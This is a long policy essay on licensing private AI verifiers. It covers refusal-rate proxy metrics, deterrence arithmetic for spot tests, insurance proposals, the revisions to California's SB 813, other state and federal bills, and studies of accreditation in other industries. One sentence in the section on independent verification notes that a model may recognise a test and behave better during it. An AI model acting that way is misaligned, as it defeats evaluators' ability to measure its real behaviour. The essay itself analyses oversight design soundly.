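A proxy metric measures how a system performs on a task that officials hope tracks the harm. China already uses one, in a technical standard that Hadfield and Clark describe. A developer must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Including the second set is sensible because a developer could otherwise pass by making the model refuse everything.

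A good metric would block two steps of the collapse argument. Officials could base the licence on something besides methods, and a regulator with an unfamiliar method could use the shared metric to prove that it works. But a good metric is hard to maintain. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, people improve the measure and neglect what it was meant to measure. A developer could train its model on questions like the 500 in the test, and a private regulator that wants to keep its clients might help.

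Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from June 2026, compares verification to a crash test and says that verifiers should examine models with their own tools, not merely confirm that developers do what they claim. This improves on a paperwork audit, but AI testers mostly lack the data on real outcomes that they would need to validate their tests. Researchers can check whether cars' crash-test results predict injuries on real roads, but nobody can compare a model's score on a bioweapons test with the number of bioweapons attacks it would have enabled. Unlike a car, a model may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

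Fathom, drawing on guidance that OpenAI published in May 2026, points out that what a model can do depends on the tools, memory and computing budget around it, so testing the model alone doesn't show what the full system can do. A reassuring score may mean that the model is harmless or that the tester gave it poor tools. A lenient regulator could easily choose poor tools, and officials who saw only the score would not know.

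### Spot tests

Spot tests mainly block the third step, because a regulator that wins clients by being lenient now risks losing its licence. They might also help with the fourth step. Officials who can check a regulator's results have less need to approve its methods in advance, so regulators could keep using different methods.

A spot test could involve attacking a client's model or repeating the regulator's own work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies. One method they suggest it consider is having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would expose carelessness without requiring anyone to measure catastrophe risk, but it would miss a mistake that the whole profession makes, because the second auditor would make it too.

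Spot tests alone leave large gaps. Officials can test only the systems they know about, and a result may go out of date when the company next changes its settings. Also, if skilled attackers can eventually break almost any model, a successful attack proves little about whether the model's regulator was careless. Officials would need the process records to show that a diligent regulator would have found the same weakness.

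### How good a spot test has to be

Suppose a private regulator can save $4 million a year by being lax, but would lose a licence worth $20 million if the government caught it. Being lax is profitable on average only if the chance of losing the licence in a given year is below 20%, since 20% of $20 million is $4 million.

One spot test a year that detects laxness half the time is easily enough, since the expected loss is then $10 million. The best argument for a mixed regime is that officials need to catch only a little more than one in five lax regulators and do not need to know how likely a catastrophe is.

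Running more tests can partly make up for weak ones. If one test detects laxness only 10% of the time, the expected loss is $2 million, which is too little to stop the regulator from cutting corners. Two independent tests detect it 19% of the time, which is still slightly too low. Three detect it 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), which is enough to make laxness unprofitable.

| Tests in a year | Chance of losing the licence | Expected loss | Does laxness pay? |
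|---|---|---|---|
| One test that detects 50% | 50% | $10.0 million | No |
| One test that detects 10% | 10% | $2.0 million | Yes |
| Three independent 10% tests | 27% | $5.4 million | No |
| Three 10% tests that always miss together | 10% | $2.0 million | Yes |
| Three independent 10% tests, but the government revokes only half the time | 14% | $2.7 million | Yes |
| Three independent 10% tests, but the licence is worth $10 million | 27% | $2.7 million | Yes |

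The weakest assumption is that the tests are independent. Teams that use the same public test questions and attack software will tend to miss the same things. Suppose they can detect only a quarter of the ways a regulator might cut corners, and each test has a 40% chance of catching any one of those. One test still catches laxness 10% of the time, but three catch it only 19.6% of the time, and no number of tests would catch it more than 25% of the time.

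Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum have overlapping staff and depend on the same charitable money, some of it with ties to the AI industry. Shared funding is a reason to doubt that three such groups count as three independent tests, though it doesn't prove that they would make the same mistakes. More than 100 signatories of the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) ask AI companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree. Such disagreements would at least help officials see how independent the evaluators are.

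The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a diligent regulator has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of the three tests. It then has a 14% chance of losing its licence each year, for an expected loss of about $2.9 million on top of the $4 million it spends on diligence. A lax regulator expects to lose only $5.4 million in total, so being lax is again cheaper. Deterrence depends on the difference between a lax regulator's chance of punishment and a diligent one's, which here must be above 20 percentage points.

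The government must also carry out its threat to revoke licences. If it does so only half the time after catching a lax regulator, it needs five independent tests, each with a 10% chance of catching laxness, instead of three. Hadfield and Clark cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, because the US aviation regulator had the authority to oversee Boeing's safety work but lacked the funds to do it properly. A shortage of regulators makes the threat even less believable. If there are only two and one loses its licence, all its clients must move to the other, which may lack the staff to take them and would have no competitor. A government could impose a fine instead, but a $5 million fine would deter laxness only if officials caught it more than 80% of the time.

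Competition itself can weaken the deterrent. A licence is worth $20 million because the regulator expects future profits, and price competition reduces those profits. If the value of the licence falls to $10 million, the required chance of detection doubles to 40%. Governments that want competition to lower prices therefore need better spot tests, or some other penalty such as a large deposit that a lax regulator would forfeit. (Whether inspectors respond to random checks as the arithmetic predicts is a question for field experiments.)

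### A model of regulators who stop looking

In *Both eyes open*, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The-Anh Han study these incentives with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. Their model has one population of private regulators and one of AI companies, and the government sets the rewards. Each regulator decides whether to pay for good detection. In their main example, a good regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a lax regulator never does.

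The companies race each other to build a valuable new system. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings, and a regulator that catches it slows it to half the speed of a safe company. Each company sees how good its regulator is before deciding whether to do safety work, so it can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a good regulator. The most important cases are in what the paper calls the dilemma zone, where companies left alone would skip safety work even though society would be better off if they did it.

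The government can reward regulators in two ways. One is "bounty incentives", which pay a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. These fail because companies behave well under a good regulator, so the regulator spends money on detection and has nobody to catch. Regulators learn to stop spending, companies go back to neglecting safety, and the result is about the same as having no regulatory market.

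Under "vigilant incentives", the government pays every regulator and takes the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. If good detection costs 1 and the payment is 1.2, a good regulator whose clients behave earns 0.2, while a lax regulator whose clients cut corners earns nothing. Good regulation and safe behaviour then spread through the dilemma zone, provided that detection is reliable enough to change what companies do and the payment covers the cost of detection. They don't spread completely, because some companies become safe regardless of their regulator, regulators respond by becoming lax, and unsafe behaviour returns.

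In these payoffs, the government always discovers an unsafe company that a regulator has missed. Suppose instead that it discovers one with probability *q*. A lax regulator then keeps its payment whenever the government also misses the company, so good detection is more profitable only if the payment times *q* is greater than 1, the cost of good detection. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83% of the companies that regulators miss. If it discovered only 10%, the payment would have to be more than ten times the cost of good detection. This is the same condition as in the licence calculation, with the payment in place of the licence.

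Bova and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, writing that vigilant incentives need a government that understands the newest systems and can monitor companies independently. Their model therefore supports the mixed regime only if spot tests work. But officials in the model only have to detect unsafe behaviour by a company, which is easier than detecting a small change in the risk of catastrophe, as long as somebody knows which behaviour is unsafe.

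### Could insurers do it instead?

AI Frontiers' essay on AI developers and their referees proposes replacing hired verifiers, such as those in the FRONTIER Act (a bill in the US Congress), with mandatory liability insurance. A verifier that misjudges a developer loses at most its licence, whereas an insurer that does so pays the claims out of its own capital. The possible loss in the deterrence calculation would therefore rise from a $20 million licence to billions of dollars.

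The insurer still has to set a price. Suppose a developer has either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, as in the earlier example of good and lax oversight, and its policy pays up to $10 billion. Ignoring overheads, the fair premium is $10 million a year in the first case and $100 million in the second. An insurer with a handful of clients might wait decades before it could tell from its claims which premium was right. If the catastrophe did $1 trillion of damage, $990 billion would fall on someone else, and the insurer would have no financial reason to prevent that loss.

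People who know the insurance business have raised the same problem. A post from the Institute for Law and AI predicts that insurers will have too few incidents to model catastrophic AI risks, and notes that insurers without good data on cyberattacks struggled to help their customers prevent them. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found in June 2026 that current AI evaluations are not fit for underwriting and warned that insurers without a usable test end up "pricing uncertainty rather than risk". According to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, three insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, asked US regulators for permission to explore excluding liabilities from business use of AI.

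Several proposals address this by reintroducing verifiers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that governments license independent verification organizations to give insurers a basis for pricing, with federal money covering catastrophic losses that the private market cannot absorb. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Developers rated riskier on an index of safety practices would pay their investors more, and the index would need standardised independent assessments. Both schemes would make more money depend on the assessments without making them more accurate.

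The most careful defence of insurance is *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* by Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI. Trout argues that insurers can help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent them. Insurers can be useful without an exact price, because they can refuse cover, demand particular safeguards and pay for safety research. But they can also compete by charging too little, and insurance can make customers less careful.

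Trout proposes a narrow mandate to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally served by one specialised insurer that the developers own together. That might work better than several insurers undercutting each other, but it gives up competition among overseers, which was the reason for a regulatory market.

Insurers probably cannot price harms that regulators are unable to measure, at least the rarest ones. They could still improve a mixed regime by adding a large margin to the premium when they cannot test a model, which would give the developer a reason to let testers in.

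### If the government can test, why license anyone?

One objection to spot tests is that the government can expose a lax regulator only if it has skilled attackers, secure access to advanced models and a view about what counts as a failure. Without these it could not deter anyone, but with all of them it could test the companies itself, so the mixed regime looks either ineffective or unnecessary.

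Part of Hadfield and Clark's reply is that there would be far fewer regulators than companies for a government to supervise. AVERI's cost estimates give a rough idea of the saving. Auditing 1,000 companies at $300,000 each would cost $300 million a year, while auditing five clients of each of ten regulators would cost $15 million. Audits of ordinary AI products should be cheaper than those of advanced developers, but the ratio between the two totals would be the same. Auditing only a sample could still influence the rest of the industry, because a regulator would not know in advance which clients officials would pick.

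This reply works well for hiring software or customer-service chatbots, which thousands of companies might sell or use, but it hardly works for the most advanced models. If only five companies develop those models, the government could give all five an AAL-2 audit for about $5 million a year in total, and sampling would save little. These few developers also pose most of the risk of the rare catastrophes for which officials most need a substitute for outcome data.

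A better reply for advanced models is that checking a private regulator's work takes less skill than doing it. A government team has to find one weakness that the regulator should have caught, while the regulator has to look for all of them and invent new ways of looking. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies can invent these methods, because they struggle to hire top engineers and to take financial risks. They concede that the government would still need its own technical experts, though fewer.

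In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues find that a government regulator that detects unsafe companies as reliably as a good private one deters all of them in the dilemma zone, whereas the regulatory market deters only some. The market does better overall because private regulators give up when detection would not change companies' behaviour, which avoids slowing down companies whose risks are worth taking. But overregulation matters little in their model once the harm to outsiders is large enough. For catastrophic risks, then, the model gives little reason to prefer private regulators unless they are better at detection than the government.

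Fathom has moved some way towards this view. It wants verification to be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property. It says a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary part "more naturally than the mandatory one", but leaves open whether there should be one verifier or many.

Governments could collect a fee from developers and use it to pay competing private firms to test the models. This is a middle option between hiring all the testers themselves and letting developers choose them. Anthropic's policy framework, as Fathom summarises it, includes licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Private firms would still have a reason to invent better tests, as long as the government could tell which tests were better, and they would no longer have to please the companies they were testing.

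## What AI laws and bills require of licensed verifiers

Legislators in several US states and in Congress have tried to write something like a regulatory market into law. So far, their drafts have based licences on a verifier's expertise, methods and independence. California came closest to licensing on results. Early versions of its bill, SB 813, would have let the state drop a verifier after a model it had certified caused serious harm, but legislators removed that power before the bill became law.

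SB 813 is also the best-documented case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects every version of the bill from February 2025 to September 2026, with the votes and the analyses that legislative staff wrote along the way. These show what changed and when, though rarely why. (The AI Frontiers essay on hired referees treats SB 813 as a bill that failed. It did stall in May 2025, but it returned the following January, and the governor signed it on 9 September 2026.)

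### From "significant harm" to internal controls

In March 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the entire text of his bill SB 813 with a scheme sponsored by Fathom. The attorney general would designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time to certify AI developers or their models. Each applicant would submit a plan, and the attorney general would decide whether it ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", considering the applicant's staff, the rigour of its methods and its independence from the AI industry. Fathom expected only a handful of organisations to qualify, including itself.

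The attorney general could revoke a designation on five grounds. Four concerned the organisation itself: a misleading plan, a systematic failure to follow it, a loss of independence, or methods that new technology had made obsolete. Hadfield and Freedman's essay lists three of these. The fifth applied if a certified model caused "a significant harm". This tied revocation to results, but more crudely than an outcome target that covers all of a regulator's clients. A single accident could be enough for revocation, so an organisation with a hundred clients would have run a much greater risk than an equally careful one with two.

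Developers would have had a strong reason to get certified, because certification would have been a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee called this near-total immunity. In their example, a company notices serious faults in its certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian, and the family cannot hold the company liable.

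The staff also predicted a race to the bottom, because certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards and the attorney general might lack the capacity to monitor them. This is the third step of the collapse argument, and the staff made the prediction even though the bill let the attorney general revoke a designation over harm. The committee approved the bill 10–0 after McNerney agreed to weaken the defence to a presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. The Senate Appropriations Committee then held the bill back.

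The bill returned in January 2026 without the litigation benefit. It replaced the attorney general with a state commission and called the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). The commission would still judge whether a plan ensured acceptable mitigation of risk, but applicants would now have to define an acceptable level of risk, propose measurable metrics, set target levels with their data sources, and explain how they would check that the models they verified kept meeting the targets. The commission could revoke an IVO's designation if a verified model caused a material harm of the type that the IVO was supposed to check for.

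This version came closest to a regulatory market, but it let private applicants set the targets, whereas elected governments set them in Hadfield and Clark's model. The commission could accept or reject a plan, but not modify it. If one IVO for driving software had proposed a ceiling of two injury crashes per million miles and another a ceiling of three, and the commission had found both acceptable, developers could have chosen the laxer one.

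The January version also gave developers little reason to take part. The industry association TechNet complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 31–7.

In June 2026, McNerney moved the job of setting standards to the state. A seven-member commission would write a minimum standard, covering what California law already required of an AI system, and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond this and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety, efficacy, reliability and security. IVOs would be auditors with the expertise to apply the advanced standard. The commission would consider whether they could verify that a system had reached and would maintain an appropriate level of risk.

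In *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on 1 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the Omidyar Network, a supporter of the bill. The Omidyar Network describes a system in which California sets the outcomes and accredited experts verify whether AI systems achieve them. This description is close to Hadfield and Clark's account of their model.

However, these outcomes were requirements for AI systems, not for the organisations that verified them. The June version dropped harm as a reason to remove a verifier and replaced it with reasons based on the verifier's conduct, such as failing to follow standards, misrepresenting findings or keeping poor records. The bill therefore put more emphasis on outcomes than before, but a verifier's status no longer depended on them.

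The committee's amendments in July moved the minimum standard towards the methods of financial auditing. Auditors would assess the "operational effectiveness" of an AI system and the design and implementation of the internal controls around it. The amendments also required the commission to align its work with existing audit frameworks where practicable. The advanced standard still required demonstrable outcomes.

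It lasted until 24 August, when amendments removed the commission, both tiers of standards and the planned pilot programmes to test whether the standards worked. They also removed the criterion about verifying an appropriate level of risk. An audit still assessed whether an AI system met state law's minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security.

Two days later, amendments also redefined an audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with the law. The same amendments loosened the rule on independence. The earlier text had barred an IVO from any financial dependence on the company it assessed, but the new text let the company pay reasonable market rates as long as payment did not depend on the findings. On 30 August the Assembly passed the bill 67–6 and the Senate agreed 37–0.

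| Version of SB 813 | Who designates verifiers | What verifiers must show | Is harm by a client's model a listed ground for removal? | What a developer gains in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **March–May 2025** | Attorney general | A plan that ensures acceptable mitigation of risk | Yes, "significant harm" | A defence, later a presumption of reasonable care |
| **January 2026** | State commission | The same, with the applicant's own metrics and target levels | Yes, "material harm" of the type verified | Nothing specific |
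| **June–July 2026** | State agency, on the commission's criteria | Ability to judge risk levels and demonstrable outcomes | No | From July, the audit is relevant evidence |
| **Signed, September 2026** | Government Operations Agency | Expertise, methods, staff and independence | No | The audit is relevant evidence |

### The Act as signed

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations apply to become IVOs, which ones qualify and when to suspend them. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). California therefore has no designated IVOs yet, and the only evidence is the wording of the law.

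Applicants must submit their qualifications, the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use, and enough documentation for the agency to check both. The agency must at least consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, whether they have expert staff, how they handle conflicts of interest, and whether they are independent of the companies they assess. Almost all of these are also criteria for process accreditation.

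The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must cover six matters:

- failures to follow appropriate standards
- misrepresentations in applications, reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

None of the agency's listed reasons to act depends on results, so an independent verification organization (IVO) could approve a series of models that went on to injure people without giving the agency any of those reasons, as long as it had followed its standards and kept good records.

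But the Act leaves the agency some room to consider results. The six matters are a minimum, so the agency could add others. The item on competence could also cover results, because if officials broke an IVO-approved model with a well-known trick, they could reasonably doubt that the IVO was competent. The Act thus allows something like a spot test, but it doesn't require one, and it gives the agency no right of access to developers' models and no money to test them.

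The annual reports will do little to help officials spot lenient IVOs. Under the January version, IVOs would have reported the combined results of their assessments, the remedies they had prescribed and whether developers had complied. Under the final Act, they report summaries of their standards and methods, relevant changes to their governance or funding, and updates to their applications, and they may redact trade secrets and security information. These reports won't show officials if one IVO approves all of its forty clients while another turns away ten of its forty. That difference wouldn't prove that the first was lenient, since its clients might be safer, but it would give officials a reason to look more closely at the first.

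The Act is unclear about what an IVO does. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits internal controls. But it also requires an IVO to have expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and another clause allows an IVO to register without auditing legal compliance.

Anthropic, which supported the bill, resolved this by telling legislators in a letter that ordinary AI audits assess internal controls, while IVOs have the expertise to assess the models themselves and "check the homework" of developers. If the agency adopts this reading, an IVO's work could be far more demanding than an ISO 9001 audit. But designation would still depend on an applicant's apparent ability to assess models, with no later check on whether its assessments were right.

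### Which benefits could survive

The Act allows more variety in verifiers' methods than the collapse argument implies. California's legislators removed the state standards that would have pushed verifiers towards the same methods, and applicants can still propose their own metrics and methods. For example, one IVO could rely on automated attacks and another on long conversations between experts and the model.

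The agency could narrow this variety later. It must align its criteria with existing audit frameworks where feasible, and the working groups that advise it must include engineers from competing AI companies.

Specialisation could also survive, and IVOs might still work across state borders. Fathom, writing about an earlier version of the bill, compared IVOs to professions whose licences are recognised in other states, and hoped that California's scheme would become a national standard by default. Other states would only have to trust California's judgement of an organisation's expertise, and their recognition would not make its verdicts more reliable.

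Investment is more doubtful because SB 813 does not require any company to buy oversight. Demand would have to come from customers who want reassurance, developers preparing for lawsuits, or other laws that require audits. Courts may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive to a claim that an AI system caused harm. That gives cautious developers some reason to pay for an audit, but a much weaker one than the 2025 defence did.

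Fathom also predicted a race to the top, in which verified companies gain an advantage over their competitors. This would work best if customers could tell a strict verifier from a lenient one. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems verified by different IVOs would learn each IVO's methods from the annual reports, but not how often those methods catch a fault.

The loss of public targets does less damage in California's scheme than in a true regulatory market, where private regulators exercise public authority and so need more legitimacy. The state's independent verification organizations (IVOs) have no power over a company that doesn't hire them, and the agency must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

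### An industry case for more accreditation

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed the bill in a letter dated 25 August, the day before the final amendments. It welcomed the removal of the commission and the state standards but argued that creating IVOs was still premature. It said that California had not decided which uses of AI needed outside verification or what an audit should examine, and that official designation might favour particular methods before anyone knew which were best.

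The alliance also objected that the bill would make a poor accreditation scheme. The bill did not require applicants to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation under a recognised framework or independent validation of their methods. It also lacked meaningful criteria for judging whether an applicant's metrics were sound. The state could therefore endorse organisations of very different quality. The alliance wanted California to rely on national and international accreditation and on standards from bodies such as ISO, whose AI committee had published more than twenty. For companies using AI in high-risk settings, it preferred risk management programmes and impact assessments, which the companies conduct themselves.

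It also objected on legal grounds that the bill counted audits as relevant evidence if they followed a standard "identified" under the Act, but did not establish who would identify standards or how. Companies might feel obliged to buy audits to protect themselves in court, which would make the scheme less voluntary.

The criticism of the qualifications is fair, and the final amendments addressed only a little of it. But requiring recognised accreditation would not fix the main problem, because ISO's management standard for AI lets the company decide the technical substance. The most useful item on the alliance's list is independent validation, which would require evidence that a method finds what it should. For the rarest harms, that evidence would have to come from test cases with known faults, since there are no real outcomes to compare.

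Supporters answered some of this, though most were defending earlier versions of the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that technical requirements written into a statute could be out of date before they took effect, and that a standing body could keep them current. Fathom argued that IVOs could revise their methods as the technology changed. These are good reasons not to put test procedures in a statute, but they are less persuasive as a defence of the final Act, because it no longer has the standing body and an agency could update an outcome target as easily as a list of qualifications.

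Anthropic's defence fits the final version better. The company called designating IVOs a "simple but important step" towards a supply of qualified evaluators, and said more work remained on requiring safeguards and having experts evaluate them.

Taken together, two objections from business groups are circular. According to the committee's staff, a group of business associations that included TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce said they opposed an earlier auditing bill partly because AI auditors lacked professional standards and a working market. A year or so later, the Business Software Alliance opposed a framework for approving auditors partly because California did not yet require audits. Different organisations made these arguments, and each is reasonable by itself, but accepting both would rule out starting with either the auditors or the requirement to hire them.

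### Other states and Congress

SB 813 originally had a companion bill, AB 1405, which would set up a state registry of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. Until August, SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 became law, but the final Act dropped that condition. AB 1405 was still in the Senate Appropriations Committee in July. Companies and officials could use a registry to find auditors, but it would not create demand for audits.

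Legislators had already removed audit requirements from two other California laws, SB 53 on advanced models and SB 243 on companion chatbots. According to CalMatters, staff found in late August 2026 that California had still not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI.

Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. State officials can see the full report, and the public gets a summary.

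The auditor checks whether the company is following its plan and meeting the law's other requirements. This is useful because a company might neglect its plan after publishing it, but the auditor could correctly report full compliance with a plan that doesn't work.

The fullest federal version of the idea is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. The IVO would check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its safety framework, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. The second task is harder than anything the Illinois auditors must do, because it requires judging whether the plan is good enough.

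| Measure | Status | Who approves verifiers | Basis for approval | Must developers hire one? | Does the government test AI systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 813** | Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Expertise, methods, staff, independence | No | Not required |
| **California AB 1405** | In committee in July 2026 | State registry | Enrolment as an auditor | Only if another law requires an audit | No role described |
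| **Illinois SB 315** | Enacted in 2026 | No licensing body described | Audits must follow accepted standards and best practices | Yes, every year, if large | No role described |
| **Great American AI Act** | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Federal center | Qualifications, conflict rules, standards of practice | Yes, twice a year, if large | Yes |

The Great American AI Act comes closest to a mixed regime. The center would license the organisations that audit developers (IVOs) and also evaluate AI systems itself, so it could discover that an IVO had missed something. But the listed ground for suspending or revoking a licence is failure to comply with the Act. Whether a bad test result counted against an IVO might therefore depend on how strictly the center wrote its standards of practice. If it didn't count, the tests would do little to deter IVOs from being lenient.

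Other states have been more cautious. TechNet's letter on SB 813 mentions an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5, and Virginia has chosen a study. A pilot could be more informative than a statute if officials used it to retest some of the systems that verifiers had approved. Officials would learn little about quality if they recorded only how many companies took part and whether they were satisfied.

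More recent federal proposals rely more on the government. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares three of them, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the bill whose hired verifiers AI Frontiers criticised, would set no binding federal safety standards, so anyone checking a developer under it would have no federal safety level to check against. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so the government would license the model and not just the organisation that checks it.

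The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, departs furthest from a regulatory market because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would not have to win clients, which would remove the main reason to expect leniency. For the few companies that build the most advanced models, using government evaluators may be more practical than licensing several private firms to do the same work and then testing those firms. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

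But public evaluators can't count catastrophes that haven't happened either. Their superiors would find it just as hard to tell a thorough evaluator from a careless one, and the government would have to find enough skilled people. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, and the models would change several times in that period.

### Why the results disappeared

These laws and bills support the prediction that regulatory markets for AI collapse into accreditation better than they support the explanation that outcomes cannot be measured. Legislators who tried to write licences for AI verifiers did end up with accreditation. But if measurement were the reason, one would expect them to have kept outcomes as a test where they are easy to measure. SB 813 covers every kind of AI system, so legislators could have let the agency act on crash rates for driving software and unequal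 error rates for hiring tools, while using expert judgement for bioweapons. Instead, they removed harm as a ground for action for all systems.

Industry opposition is a plausible alternative explanation for the changes. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance all opposed the bill or demanded changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented many of the July amendments as responses to stakeholders, and the August amendments gave the software industry much of what it wanted. The timing fits, but none of the analyses explains why harm stopped being a ground for removal in June or why the definition of an audit changed on 26 August.

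However, the explanations based on opposition and measurement partly overlap. In April 2025 the Chamber of Commerce asked what would count as "significant harm" and wanted objective criteria in place of "acceptable mitigation of risk". Consumer and technology groups that thought the bill was too weak also complained that the attorney general's instructions were too general. Both sides can easily attack an outcome that nobody has defined, and legislators who want to pass a bill can avoid the argument by requiring qualified staff instead.

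Cost probably also contributed to the commission's removal. On 5 August, staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee wrote that the cost of the commission and its standards was unknown but probably in the tens of millions of dollars. The state would have had to hire AI experts and new staff in an agency that had opened only in July. Amendments removed the commission less than three weeks later. If cost was the reason, California's experience is better evidence of what a state is willing to pay for than of what officials could measure with a larger budget. It would still be a problem for Hadfield and Clark's model, which depends on a government that can judge private regulators' results.

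SB 813 was also never a full regulatory market, because no version of it required developers to hire a verifier. This may have made a results-based licence harder to keep. An organisation might risk losing its designation over one harmful model if developers valued certification enough to pay well for it. Once the bill no longer offered a defence against lawsuits, the same risk could have discouraged anyone from applying.

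Illinois's law makes audits compulsory, but its auditors check compliance and internal controls. Opposition from OpenAI and Anthropic can't be the reason the law lacks outcome targets, because both companies publicly supported it. They might have opposed a law that judged auditors or developers on results, but Illinois did not test this.

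## Studies of accreditation and competing inspectors in other industries

The collapse claim depends on the assumptions that accrediting a company's processes does little for its results, and that inspectors who compete for clients become lenient when nobody measures the quality of their work. Researchers have tested both assumptions in industries where injuries, failed emissions tests and bond defaults can be counted. They found that accreditation can reduce harms by a fair amount, at least common ones. They also found signs that competition makes inspectors more lenient, though the effect in the most detailed study is small, and researchers disagree about its effect on credit ratings.

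### Whether accredited processes improve results

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. A site earned a certificate by adopting certain procedures, without having to reach any particular injury rate, so the standard is a good test of process accreditation.

Simply comparing injury rates at certified and uncertified sites would be misleading, because safer sites may be more likely to apply for certificates (selection). Suppose uncertified factories have 5 injuries a year per 100 workers and certified factories have 3.2. If the certified factories had 4 before they applied, and similar factories without certificates stayed at 4, then selection explains 1.0 of the 1.8-injury gap and certification explains 0.8.

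*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found that US workplaces that sought certificates already had fewer injuries than comparable sites, and that certification reduced injuries further. The study combined certification records for 1995 to 2016, from some of the world's largest certification firms, with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It matched certified sites with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in the two groups. It estimated that certification cut injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

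The main weakness of this estimate is that matching accounts only for differences that appear in the data. A company might hire a better safety director who reduces injuries and also applies for the certificate, and a researcher could easily attribute the reduction to the certificate.

Certification can help a customer find a safe supplier whether it makes companies safer or safer companies are more likely to seek it. A government that makes certification compulsory gains only from the improvement certification causes, because careless companies then have certificates too. That improvement might also be smaller at companies that never wanted a certificate.

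Selection is a bigger problem in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010), which studied ISO 9001, the quality management standard, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. But a company heading for bankruptcy probably won't spend money on a certificate, so the difference may partly reflect which companies could afford to apply. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters that survived, but total injury costs did not.

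The two studies used different samples and methods, so their results can only be compared loosely. Still, the safety standard seems to have reduced injuries much more than the quality standard did. A general AI management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 might likewise do little to reduce a danger that its procedures don't address.

Companies chose to adopt both of these standards. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) similarly worry that companies may join voluntary pollution programmes to take credit for reductions they already expected to make. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied compulsory rules in fourteen US states, which require industrial plants to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing pollution. Using data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants, Bennear found that plants in these states reduced their toxic releases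 more than plants elsewhere.

This is closer to a regulatory market, because plants in those states could not opt out. But states that pass such rules may also put pressure on polluters in other ways. Plants also report their own releases, and a plant that has just had to write a pollution plan may start counting them differently.

A review summarised in the Institute for Work & Health's *Workplace health and safety management systems show promise* (2007) found mostly positive results for these systems, but too few high-quality studies to recommend for or against any particular one.

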